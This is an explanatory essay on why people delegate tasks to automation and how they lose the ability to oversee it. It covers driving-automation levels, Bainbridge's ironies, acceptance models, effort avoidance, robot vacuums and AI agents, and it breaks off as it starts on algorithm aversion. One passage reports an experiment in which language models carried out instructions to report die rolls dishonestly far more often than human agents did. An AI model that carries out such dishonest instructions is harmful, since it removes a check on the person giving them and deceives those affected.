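# Why people hand over tasks to automated technology, and how they lose the ability to check it

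## What is handed over, and what the person is still expected to do

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. This is close to the definition in *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on human-computer interaction, and it includes autopilots, spelling correction and programs that write other programs. Delegation means giving a machine or another person the authority to carry out a task on one's behalf. Someone who delegates a task stops doing most or all of it but usually remains answerable for the result. Research on this arrangement began with safety-critical systems such as aircraft and industrial plants, and now extends to cars and office software.

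Someone might start a robot vacuum, go out, and look at the floor in the evening. A driver on a motorway switches on a system that steers and holds the car's speed, but keeps watching the road. An office worker asks an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or code editor) to edit a set of files. The agent may pause for a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Otherwise the user sees little until the agent finishes, and then has to decide whether the work is right.

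Doing a task, watching it happen and checking the result are separate jobs. In all three cases the machine does most of the task, but the person's remaining job differs. The vacuum's owner only has to check the floor, which is easy because dirt is visible and a missed corner just needs another pass. The driver has to watch during the drive, because a missed hazard results in a collision, which a check afterwards can't prevent. The office worker mostly has to check the finished file, which can be harder than it looks because a file may open normally and still contain a wrong figure.

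### Who has to watch: the levels of driving automation

The car industry has precise terms for what the person still has to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels describe how the work is divided between the person and the system, not how well the car drives.

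At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed. The driver does everything else, which means watching for hazards, supervising the system, and immediately taking over all the driving when necessary. This is necessary because the system can detect and respond to only some of what happens on the road. SAE International (2021) tells drivers in a chart, "You must constantly supervise these support features".

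At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a fixed area or a stretch of motorway, and it also deals with its own failures. Nobody has to watch, and nobody has to answer a request to take over. One of the standard's examples is a motorway system whose user has fallen asleep by the time the motorway ends. The car alerts the user, gets no response, and brings itself to a condition of minimal risk, for instance by pulling over. SAE calls this level "high driving automation"; driverless operation is the plainer name. (Level 3 lies between the two. The person may stop watching but must take over when the system asks.)

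On an uneventful trip, Level 2 and Level 4 driving automation can feel the same from the driver's seat. But at Level 2 the driver has to notice when something is wrong, while at Level 4 the system has to detect it.

Two details of the standard also matter outside cars. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, not to the vehicle, so a person's duties can change during a journey. And a role is what the design requires of a person, whatever that person does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. The standard therefore assigns a duty regardless of whether people can perform it. SAE International also notes that these roles are technical, not legal.

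Level 4 does not require especially advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at that level for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can reach them. A robot vacuum in a closed room is more like such a shuttle than a Level 2 car, because nobody has to supervise it while it runs.

The driving levels don't fit AI agents well, because users seldom watch each action as it happens. A ten-step scale that Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce fits them better. At step 5, the computer acts if the person approves. At step 6, the person has a set time in which to veto the action. At step 7, the computer acts and then informs the person. An agent that stops for permission is at step 5. If the same agent is left to run and report at the end, it is at step 7, and its user has to check all the work at once instead of making a series of small decisions.

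### Informed oversight and its five conditions

Informed oversight is a person's ability to tell what a machine is doing, judge whether it is right, and change the outcome in time. It depends on five things:

1. The person knows the machine's limits. This takes a mental model, a working idea of what the machine does, how it does it and where it fails.
2. The person is attending to the machine, or to its work, when it matters.
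3. There is enough time to act, and there are means of acting: a brake, a stop button, a way to undo.
4. The person has the skill to use those means well.
5. There is evidence about the result that the person can see and interpret.

Part of this list comes from *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), a long paper by an MIT safety engineer, and the conditions about skill and knowing the machine come mainly from Bainbridge, discussed below. *Safety III* gives three requirements for people to be able to rescue a system in trouble. They must learn of the hazardous state soon enough to prevent the loss, they must have accurate and timely information about the state of the system, and the design must leave them some action that leads out of danger. Leveson's simplest example of such an action is the "undo" button. She also cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the operators may have known what to do,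 but the tsunami had flooded the basement containing the electrical supply they needed.

How much each condition matters depends on the task. A robot vacuum's owner can oversee it adequately without knowing how it navigates or being there while it runs, because any dirt it misses stays on the floor and the owner can sweep it up. Overseeing Level 2 driving automation depends almost entirely on attention, time and skill. With an AI agent, the user can check the work carefully afterward instead of watching, as long as the agent's actions can be reversed. Sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file can't be reversed, so the permission prompt is the user's last useful chance to check those actions.

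The conditions also help people judge an error afterwards. If the person in charge lacked the time, the means or the evidence, paying more attention would not have changed the outcome, and the design is at least partly at fault.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the best-known account of why these conditions tend to fail. It is mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room supervise continuous industrial production. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. The central irony is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become.

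Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are "an arbitrary collection of tasks", not chosen because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

The design adds monitoring to these leftover tasks. The operator must check that the automation is working properly, and call for help or take over if it is not. But the plant installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and that judgement may be unreliable if human judgement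 was inadequate for the task in the first place. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Monitoring is also boring, and she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

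Operators who only monitor a process lose practice at controlling it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that this timing fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people build that knowledge by using it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

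A third, shorter-lived kind of knowledge is a sense of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone monitoring an automated process who must suddenly act is "out of the loop", meaning no longer aware of the current situation because a machine has been handling it.

In a takeover, the person resumes the task because something has gone wrong. The situation probably calls for unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but after long monitoring is likely to be neither. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it was too late to correct. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in operator training.

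Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, matched these steps to accidents in a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*. In one case, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control with seconds to spare and landed safely. Investigators faulted the captain partly for not monitoring the instruments properly.

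The case closely fits Bainbridge's account, including the point about camouflage. The fit is not perfect, because the investigators also thought the captain would probably have avoided the accident by switching off the autopilot as soon as the engine lost thrust, as pilots train to do. Accidents picked because they match a theory can show that the mechanism is real, but not how common it is or how many accidents the same autopilots prevented.

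### Which steps evidence can test

Parts of the argument are true almost by definition. If designers automate everything they can, the remaining tasks are the ones they could not automate. If a machine returns control only when it cannot handle the situation, people will get control back at difficult moments. The empirical question is how often designers work this way. Hornbæk and colleagues describe automating everything possible as a popular strategy, but they list two others: giving each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, and dividing the work by cost.

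Other steps are claims about people, and they could turn out to be false, or true only of some tasks:

- Attention to a quiet display fails within about half an hour. Bainbridge rests this on vigilance studies, citing Mackworth's work of 1950, and later research on monitoring bears on it directly.
- Skills decay when people do not use them. She cites no study for the decay itself, and how fast it happens, and to which skills, is a matter for measurement.
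- People who have only ever monitored a process do not come to understand it well enough to handle a new fault.
- Rebuilding a picture of the current situation takes time, possibly more than an emergency allows.

Checking is an "impossible task" when the only way to check a decision is to make it again at the machine's speed. Plenty of work is easier to check. Judging whether a floor is clean is easier than cleaning it, and someone reviewing an agent's edits can spend an afternoon on them and run tests. So this step of the argument, which fits the control room, applies only partly to finished work. The step about lost practice probably applies better, since a person who no longer writes code must still be able to read it.

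### Is human variability the problem?

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's method to human factors, the field that adopted her work. They object that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts. They trace this habit to Paul Fitts, one of its founders, who wrote in 1951 of the fallibility of man relative to machine. On this view, variation in how people do the same job, from day to day and from case to case, is a defect that training, procedures, design and automation should remove.

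Hollnagel and Dekker think people keep systems running by adapting, because work as designers imagine it never quite matches work as people do it. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring equipment was usable only after an elaborate set-up routine, which the staff had worked out themselves and repeated before each procedure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. The paper ends by describing the "Worker-as-Imagined", who is "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary".

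Bainbridge was already partway to this view. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The criticism also applies to any list of conditions for oversight, which can easily end up describing an ideal supervisor unlike real people.

The fullest reply, by Leveson, predates the 2024 paper and concerns Hollnagel's earlier books. She argues that he attacks a straw man, and that engineers have long counted on operators not to follow procedures blindly. Some constraints are plainly good, such as prescribing software that flags a lethal dose. To adapt, people also need information and working controls, which only the design can supply. Her strongest point is that operators cannot tell from experience whether an improvisation is safe, because it may work for years only because the conditions for an accident have not yet coincided. In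 her later paper *Safety-III*, she argues that variability is a safety concern only when behaviour moves outside safe limits.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hollnagel and Dekker also want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", and quotations from 1951 are weak evidence of what the field believes now. The part of their criticism that still holds is a warning against putting the burden on the supervisor. The designer provides the time, means and evidence, and a supervisor who lacks them cannot make up for it by trying harder.

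Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that some of the field's terms are labels that pass for explanations. Their main example was automation complacency. An operator is said to have missed a failure because of complacency, but the missed failure is itself the evidence of complacency, so no observation could refute the explanation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that researchers can measure such concepts separately from performance and can falsify claims about them. However, the concepts they defended were situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust, not complacency.

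Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, consider the 2004 critique thoroughly debunked. They cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies using objective measures of situation awareness found that it predicted performance, with a mean correlation of 0.46. That correlation is respectable but leaves nearly four fifths of the variation in performance unexplained. They also acknowledge a rival analysis that found the link weak, but fault it for ignoring how different aspects of awareness relate to different aspects of performance. Defining complacency by behaviour, as monitoring a machine less closely than its actual failures call for, avoids the circularity. An investigator then has to establish how often the person should have looked, and how often they did, before calling them complacent.

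## Deciding to hand over a task: saved time, saved effort and other motives

A person can do a whole task, hand all of it to a machine, or hand over some parts and keep the rest. The user of an AI agent can make this choice again for every file. Most people would probably say they hand over tasks to save time or trouble. Researchers have tested this explanation by asking people what they intend to do and by watching what they choose, and the two methods give rather different results.

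### Usefulness, ease of use and the intention to use

The technology acceptance model is the standard account of why people start using a computer system. It is based on two beliefs: that the system would improve one's performance at work (perceived usefulness) and that using it would take no effort (perceived ease of use). *A review of technology acceptance by older adults* (2011) describes a version in which both beliefs shape a person's attitude to the system. Attitude and perceived usefulness then shape the intention to use it, which leads to use.

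Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, measured beliefs about usefulness and ease of use with six statements each. One usefulness statement, reprinted in MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness*, is that the product would let the person finish work tasks more quickly. People rate how likely they think this is on a seven-point scale. Davis tried the questionnaire on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they already used a program and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use one, so it accounted for about 40% of the variation in reported use and 72% in predicted use. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis's analysis also suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because an easy system seems more useful.

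A companion study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989), compared people's intentions to use a technology with their later use of it. After 14 weeks, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded with time, and social pressure had no effect. Intention correlated with use at 0.63, leaving about 60% of the variation in use unexplained.

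Later models added more causes, such as the views of colleagues and bosses. Blut, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, pooled results from 737,112 users to assess the best-known of these models. They proposed extending it again to include the technology's cost and compatibility, and the user's education and taste for new things.

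*User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025) combined a meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20 interviews. Usefulness and trust predicted acceptance, but ease of use had only a weak effect, perhaps because a self-driving car leaves so little to operate. Acceptance also depended on whether people felt they would lose autonomy and personal control, and on information from other people. An earlier meta-analysis of 36 studies, *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, similarly ranked trust first, then usefulness and perceived risk, and ease of use last.

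In *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a review of 35 articles, people who knew more about automated vehicles were less inclined to use them. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that people hand over driving because they understand the technology.

### From intention to use

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. *What Drives People's Willingness to Adopt Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that most studies asked travellers about a hypothetical vehicle, not yet on sale, in hypothetical road conditions. Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, observed that researchers usually validate the model against intention, not use. People also report their beliefs and their intention on the same form, and someone who likes the idea of a self-driving car will tend to mark both highly, which can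 inflate the correlation between them. Davis's strongest correlation, 0.85, was with people's predictions of their own use.

Records from cars show that many owners of automated driving systems rarely or never use them. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites data from owners of General Motors vehicles with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system. On 28% of these vehicles, nobody had ever switched it on. Among the rest, nearly half had it on for less than a tenth of the distance they drove on roads where it worked. In a trial of Volvo's system, individual drivers used it for between 0.2% and 65% of their motorway miles. Some Super Cruise owners may never have wanted the feature, since carmakers sell equipment in packages. A survey that counted all owners as adopters would give little indication of how much driving they had handed over.

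### Choosing the less demanding task

Another line of research gives people a choice between easier and harder work instead of asking their opinions. Clark Hull's 1943 "law of less work", which psychologists had long accepted, holds that if two actions bring the same reward, an animal or person will gradually come to choose the less laborious one. The evidence for it concerned physical work, so *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested whether it also applies to thinking.

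In their first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen, 500 times in all. Each card showed a coloured number. People had to say whether a blue number was less than five, or whether a purple number was even. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so people could mostly keep making the same judgement. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch. Nobody told the participants about this difference.

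Participants chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. The experimenters had told everyone that the session would last an hour however they performed, so finishing early was not a motive. Avoiding mistakes does not fully explain the preference either, because the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had not noticed any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time.

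Kool and colleagues found the same preference with mental arithmetic. Sixteen people chose between subtraction problems that required carrying a digit and problems that did not, and on average they picked the simpler kind 73% of the time. But only seven of them clearly preferred the easier problems, while the other nine showed no reliable preference either way.

A later study with about 800 people, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, used a similar task and found that participants chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only less able people avoid it. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, participants were more willing to accept a painful stimulus to avoid a memory task when the task was harder.

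None of these experiments involved handing work to a machine. They show a mild, common preference for whatever takes less thought, but they don't measure how strong that preference is when someone has to get a report right. The link to automation comes from research on outside aids. Kool and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on information in front of them instead of holding it in memory. They also describe a long-standing theory that people trade effort against accuracy, so a simpler, less accurate method can be the better choice once effort is taken into account.

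*Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* also describes low effort as a reasonable adaptation rather than laziness. In this study, people choosing a film made little effort when all the options were attractive and finding the best one offered little gain. They tried harder when good films were scarce.

On this account, handing over a task makes sense when doing it would be a greater burden than instructing the machine, checking its work and putting up with the errors that get through. Checking always takes effort right away, whereas a missed error may or may not cause harm, and any harm comes later, sometimes to someone else. So the wish to save effort that leads a person to hand over a task probably also leads them to skimp on checking the result.

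### What users did when they could act or delegate

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people did when they could either do a task themselves or hand it to an AI assistant. They built a program for managing a website's posts and users, and gave 73 undergraduates the same 16 tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only ordinary menus and forms. A second group of 25 also had an AI assistant that could carry out the tasks on request, and they were free to use either method. The remaining 25 had both as well, but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

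The assistant saved clicks but not time. Students with only menus and forms averaged about 10 clicks a task, those with a free choice about 8, and those told to use the assistant about 6. Average times were 48, 52 and 47 seconds respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. These times included writing the request, waiting for the assistant and checking what it had done. Dizon and colleagues did not time these steps separately, but together the steps evidently took up any time saved by clicking less.

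Students showed no sign of holding back from delegating risky actions. The researchers had expected them to, because deletions, unlike look-ups, can destroy data. Students sent the assistant about as many messages per task for deletions (0.39) as for look-ups (0.39), and fewer for updates (0.25), though the differences between the four kinds of task were not statistically significant.

Differences between students mattered far more, accounting for about half the variation in use of the assistant. Some students told to rely on it hardly used it. Dizon and colleagues suspect that students differed in their general tendency to trust machines, which earlier research has linked to the use of automation, but they did not measure trust.

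The result about risk needs some caution, because only 25 students chose freely and a count of messages doesn't distinguish careful requests from careless ones. The records also belonged to an experiment, so a wrong deletion presumably did the student no harm. Dizon and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive, but they still advise designers not to assume that users will restrain themselves, and to provide previews, confirmations and undo for actions taken through the assistant. For users, delegating a deletion as readily as a search is a warning sign that they are acting out of habit, without considering the consequences of an error.

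### Is Level 2 driving automation anything more than a convenience?

Level 2 driving automation saves effort but not time, because the driver still has to watch the road for the whole trip. Some buyers believe it also makes them safer, and some carmakers have told them so. If that were true, safety would be a good reason to switch it on, apart from comfort.

A Level 2 system constantly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, which might stop a dangerous situation from developing. But many cars already have automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is near. To make these cars safer, a Level 2 system has to prevent crashes that emergency braking would miss, using much the same sensors.

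Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, used police crash records from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to compare crashes per mile for cars of the same make with different equipment. On motorways, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had about half the rear-end crash rate of Rogues without it. Rogues that also had Nissan's Level 2 system had a rate 26% lower than those with emergency braking alone, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to no difference.

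Much of the difference that makes the system look like a safety feature probably comes from something else about these cars or their owners. Cicchino made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less and found that the rate was 43% lower there. Drivers seldom use the system on such roads, and its steering support works at low speed only behind another vehicle, so it can't have prevented many crashes.

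For motorway crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane, Rogues with the Level 2 system did 25% better than those with lane departure prevention alone, and the gap was widest in the dark. Headlights may explain part of the difference, since Rogues with the Level 2 system were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages (IIHS, 2024). People who pay extra for driving aids may also drive differently.

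Cicchino found no significant benefit for BMWs. The rate of lane departure crashes was 11% lower, but the margin of error ran from 32% lower to 17% higher. She left out rear-end crashes because the BMWs with Level 2 also had more capable emergency braking, so she could not separate the effects of the two.

This does not rule out a safety benefit from Level 2 systems. Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on when a car crashed, and her mileage figures did not distinguish motorways from other roads. The margin of error for the BMWs is wide enough to include a real benefit. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and the systems have changed since. Cicchino also cites a study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than in similar conditions without it. But the possible gain is small, because only 6% of the crashes that American police recorded in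 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstate motorways. Drivers who used the system for half their miles on those roads could avoid at most half of those crashes.

Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, expressed a similar view at a hearing in March 2026: "These systems function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements" (quoted in Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). The hearing concerned two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation. Homendy's remark is a judgement about what the systems are for, and two crashes are too few to establish a crash rate. Ford replied that it was committed to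 safety and would seriously consider the board's recommendations, but its reply gave no figures to counter the criticism.

Newer cars do not seem to have changed this so far. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who heads vehicle research at IIHS, said of lane centring with adaptive cruise control, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." She added that drivers using it are more likely to do other things at the wheel.

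So convenience is the best-supported benefit of Level 2, though a study of crashes can't show why people switch it on. Some of that convenience is legitimate, since the driver no longer has to make constant small corrections. But for many people the larger attraction may be not having to concentrate, which Level 2 still requires them to do. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety whom Funk quotes, believes that some people buy these systems so that they can drive home drunk, but he gives no numbers. A milder and more recognisable case is the driver who switches the system on to answer messages, using attention that is still needed to supervise it.

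### Distance from responsibility

People may also delegate a task to avoid being the one who did it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a die-roll game. Participants see ten rolls and report each one, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a reported six, so they can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

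In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which three groups instructed in different ways. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Another picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, a partly dishonest one and one that always reported six. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

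| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose example data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral discomfort. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" has plainly asked for a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has asked for money and left the program to work out how to lie. The dial exaggerates the effect somewhat, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, and a person choosing at random would have landed there about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the size of the reports instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

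These figures show that people behave less honestly when they can delegate in vague terms. The second study tested whether people delegate for the freedom to be dishonest, by letting participants in the delegation groups choose between using the program and reporting for themselves. If people delegated to distance themselves from responsibility, more should have done so when they could be vague. Köbis and colleagues predicted this, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. Those who did were about as dishonest as the people who had no choice in the first study, so the option of delegating does not seem to have attracted especially dishonest people.

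The stakes were tiny, at most 60 cents, and people might be more eager to distance themselves from firing someone or making a medical decision. Research on human agents gives some support for this motive. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people who shared out money through an agent tended to choose the agents who gave away least. According to the paper's title, however, delegating to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behavior in a game about a shared risk.

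Delegating may also do little harm to a person's reputation. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were no less generous to a partner who had chosen to let a language model decide than to one for whom the model had taken over by chance.

When Köbis and colleagues let people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for dishonest reports in the die game, and they were no more likely to ask this of machines than of human agents. About half of the human agents who received an instruction to cheat fully refused, although they would have earned more by complying. Three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often. But a human assistant who might refuse is a check on the person giving the orders, and someone who switches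 to a machine can lose that check without noticing. An instruction that names the result but sets no limits on how to get it is a warning sign.

Afterwards, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. This is a stated preference, like those in the surveys about cars, and deserves the same caution.

### How much time does a robot vacuum save?

Robot vacuums are the simplest example of saved time. iRobot claims that its Roomba saves owners up to 110 hours of cleaning a year, or a little over two hours a week, according to Stone in *Autonomous Products Like Robot Vacuums Make Our Lives Easier*. The figure appears to count only the cleaning that owners no longer do, so the net saving depends on how much work the robot creates. In the table below, only the 110 hours come from iRobot. The other figures are assumptions for a household that runs the robot every other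 day, or about 180 times a year.

| Item | Assumed time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning saved (maker's maximum) | | 110 |
| Clearing cables, toys and chairs out of the way | 5 minutes a run | −15 |
| Emptying the bin | 2 minutes a run | −6 |
| Finding and freeing the robot when it gets stuck | 10 minutes, one run in ten | −3 |
| Cleaning the brushes and filter | 15 minutes a month | −3 |
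| **Saving before any checking** | | **83** |
| Looking over the floor | 2 minutes a run | −6 |
| Sweeping up what the robot missed | 3 minutes a run | −9 |
| **Saving after checking** | | **68** |

The robot is still well worth having if it saves the maker's figure of 110 hours, but that is a maximum, and upkeep and checking take the same time however little the owner used to clean. On these assumptions, someone who used to vacuum for an hour a week, or 52 hours a year, would save 25 hours a year before counting the time spent checking, and 10 after. Someone who used to vacuum for less than about 48 minutes a week would lose time.

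These numbers would differ between households. Some tidying is also necessary before vacuuming by hand, and a robot that empties its own bin saves most of the time spent on that task. Time isn't the only consideration, either. Someone who hates vacuuming may be happy to spend just as long on lighter jobs, while some people find the chore meaningful and would rather keep doing it themselves.

The 15 hours of looking and sweeping are the easiest part to leave out. The maker's claim is about hours of cleaning. Davis's two beliefs are about how well a system helps with the work and how hard it is to use, and someone reading either definition would have no prompt to think about finding the system's mistakes. Owners can also easily forget the checking, because they know from experience how long vacuuming takes, while checking comes later and in small pieces. They can also skip it, which saves the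 15 hours but leaves the floor dirtier.

A vacuum maker can reasonably leave checking out of its estimate of the time a robot saves on cleaning a floor. The omission matters more when checking is a larger part of the job, as it is with Level 2 driving automation and often with an AI agent. A manager who hands an agent a week's worth of edits and sets aside no time to read them has in effect decided in advance not to check.

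## Deciding what to keep: why people refuse some automation and later accept it

People sometimes keep all or part of a task even when automating it would save time. Some refuse a cleaning robot because they find the chore meaningful. Some abandon a forecasting program after watching it make a mistake. Others let an AI agent do nearly everything but want to approve the last step. A line of advertising or a small amount of control can later be enough to change their minds, even if the machine has not improved.

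### Chores that people find meaningful

The meaning of manual labour is how much meaning a person finds in doing tasks with their hands. The term comes from *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* (de Bellis, Johar and Poletti, 2023). The study began with 30 long interviews in Asia, Europe and North America. One Chinese interviewee worried that if machines did the simple household jobs and everything went smoothly, people would stop appreciating what they have.

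The full scale has six questions, which people answer from 1 to 7. Two are about whether manual tasks have a purpose, two about whether they are important and make the person feel significant, and two about whether they make sense and give a feeling of coherence.

In a representative survey of 1,004 people in Switzerland, de Bellis and colleagues instead used a single statement, that the respondent finds manual tasks such as cooking and cleaning meaningful. Respondents also rated four autonomous products and four conventional ones, knowing that three lottery winners would receive a product they had rated highly. Those who found manual tasks more meaningful had a weaker preference for the autonomous products, but the effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation. They were also somewhat more likely to fear forgetting how to do tasks that a machine takes over, as Bainbridge worried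 plant operators would.

The researchers then compared the Swiss sample with more than 8,000 customers of a company that sells a cooking machine. When rating how meaningful they found manual labour, owners averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the general population averaged 4.69, a gap of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. People who value manual work may be less likely to buy the machine. But owners may also find cooking by hand less meaningful once they have stopped doing it, and a single comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

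Experiments give better evidence of cause. In one, 728 North Americans recalled a manual task that either had or had not been meaningful to them, then rated a vacuum cleaner or lawn mower. Those who recalled a meaningful task rated a fully autonomous product 5.01 out of 7, while the others rated it 5.56. For a product that left part of the work to the owner, the ratings were 4.82 and 5.22, a difference that could be due to chance. De Bellis and colleagues conclude that only full automation is less appealing to people who have recalled a meaningful task. The two gaps are too similar for this experiment to establish that, but the next one, with 405 people, supports it better. People who had recalled a meaningful task rated a cooking machine or dishwasher half a point lower than the others did if it did all the work, but no lower if it left them some. The pattern was similar for cooking, which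 people saw as part of who they are, and for washing up, which they cared about less.

In the last experiment, 698 people divided 100 points between manual and mental tasks according to how much meaning each gave them. Two weeks later they chose between a robot vacuum and an ordinary one. Among those who read a plain description of the robot, the share choosing it fell by about five percentage points for every ten extra points given to manual tasks. This pattern disappeared among those who read an added line saying that the robot would free them for "more meaningful tasks and pursuits than cleaning". The line did not reliably increase the share choosing the robot overall, but it did among people who had given manual tasks about 49 points or more, just under half the sample.

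Participants made these choices on a screen and did not have to pay for a robot or live with one. If the result holds in shops, though, buyers can become less reluctant without learning anything new about how well the robot cleans or what it misses, since the extra line was about the owner's free time. The research also covers only manual work. De Bellis and colleagues suggest that people who value working with their hands may be especially willing to give mental tasks to a chatbot, but they did not test this.

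### How a robot settles into a household

Owners keep deciding how much to hand over to a machine after they buy it. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums, mops or lawn mowers. Some ran a robot once a week and others several times a day.

Schneiders and colleagues summarise earlier studies that followed households for longer. In one, Jodi Forlizzi gave six families either a Roomba or an ordinary vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor was one person's job in the families with the ordinary vacuum, but the whole household took part in those with the Roomba, and people did other chores, such as dusting, while it ran. The Roomba families also stopped planning when to vacuum and started the robot when the floor looked dirty. By the end, two of the three Roomba families had got rid of their old vacuum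 cleaner.

Owners also change their homes to suit the robot. A four-month study found that people had to adapt their rooms for it to work effectively. Verne, a researcher who recorded the experience of owning a robot mower, did less gardening by hand but more engineering and electrical work. The garden's layout also changed in ways Verne had not planned.

Three Roomba families and one garden are too few to show what usually happens, but they show how an easily reversible decision can become harder to reverse. A family that gives away its vacuum cleaner loses the simplest way to take the job back. A vacuum cleaner is cheap to replace, but a manual procedure is harder to restore after an office scraps it because the software seems to work.

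One person in a household may also end up being the only one who knows how to handle the robot. In 21 of the 24 Danish households, the researchers interviewed a single member, who said they were mainly responsible for it. The others presumably benefited from the robot too, but may not have known what to do when it failed.

None of this gives a good estimate of how often people lose interest. Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, which people who have stopped using their robots are unlikely to read. The records from cars with Super Cruise are better evidence of disuse, but they cover a very different product.

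### Losing confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a formula or program that forecasts better than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments that tested whether this reluctance comes from seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

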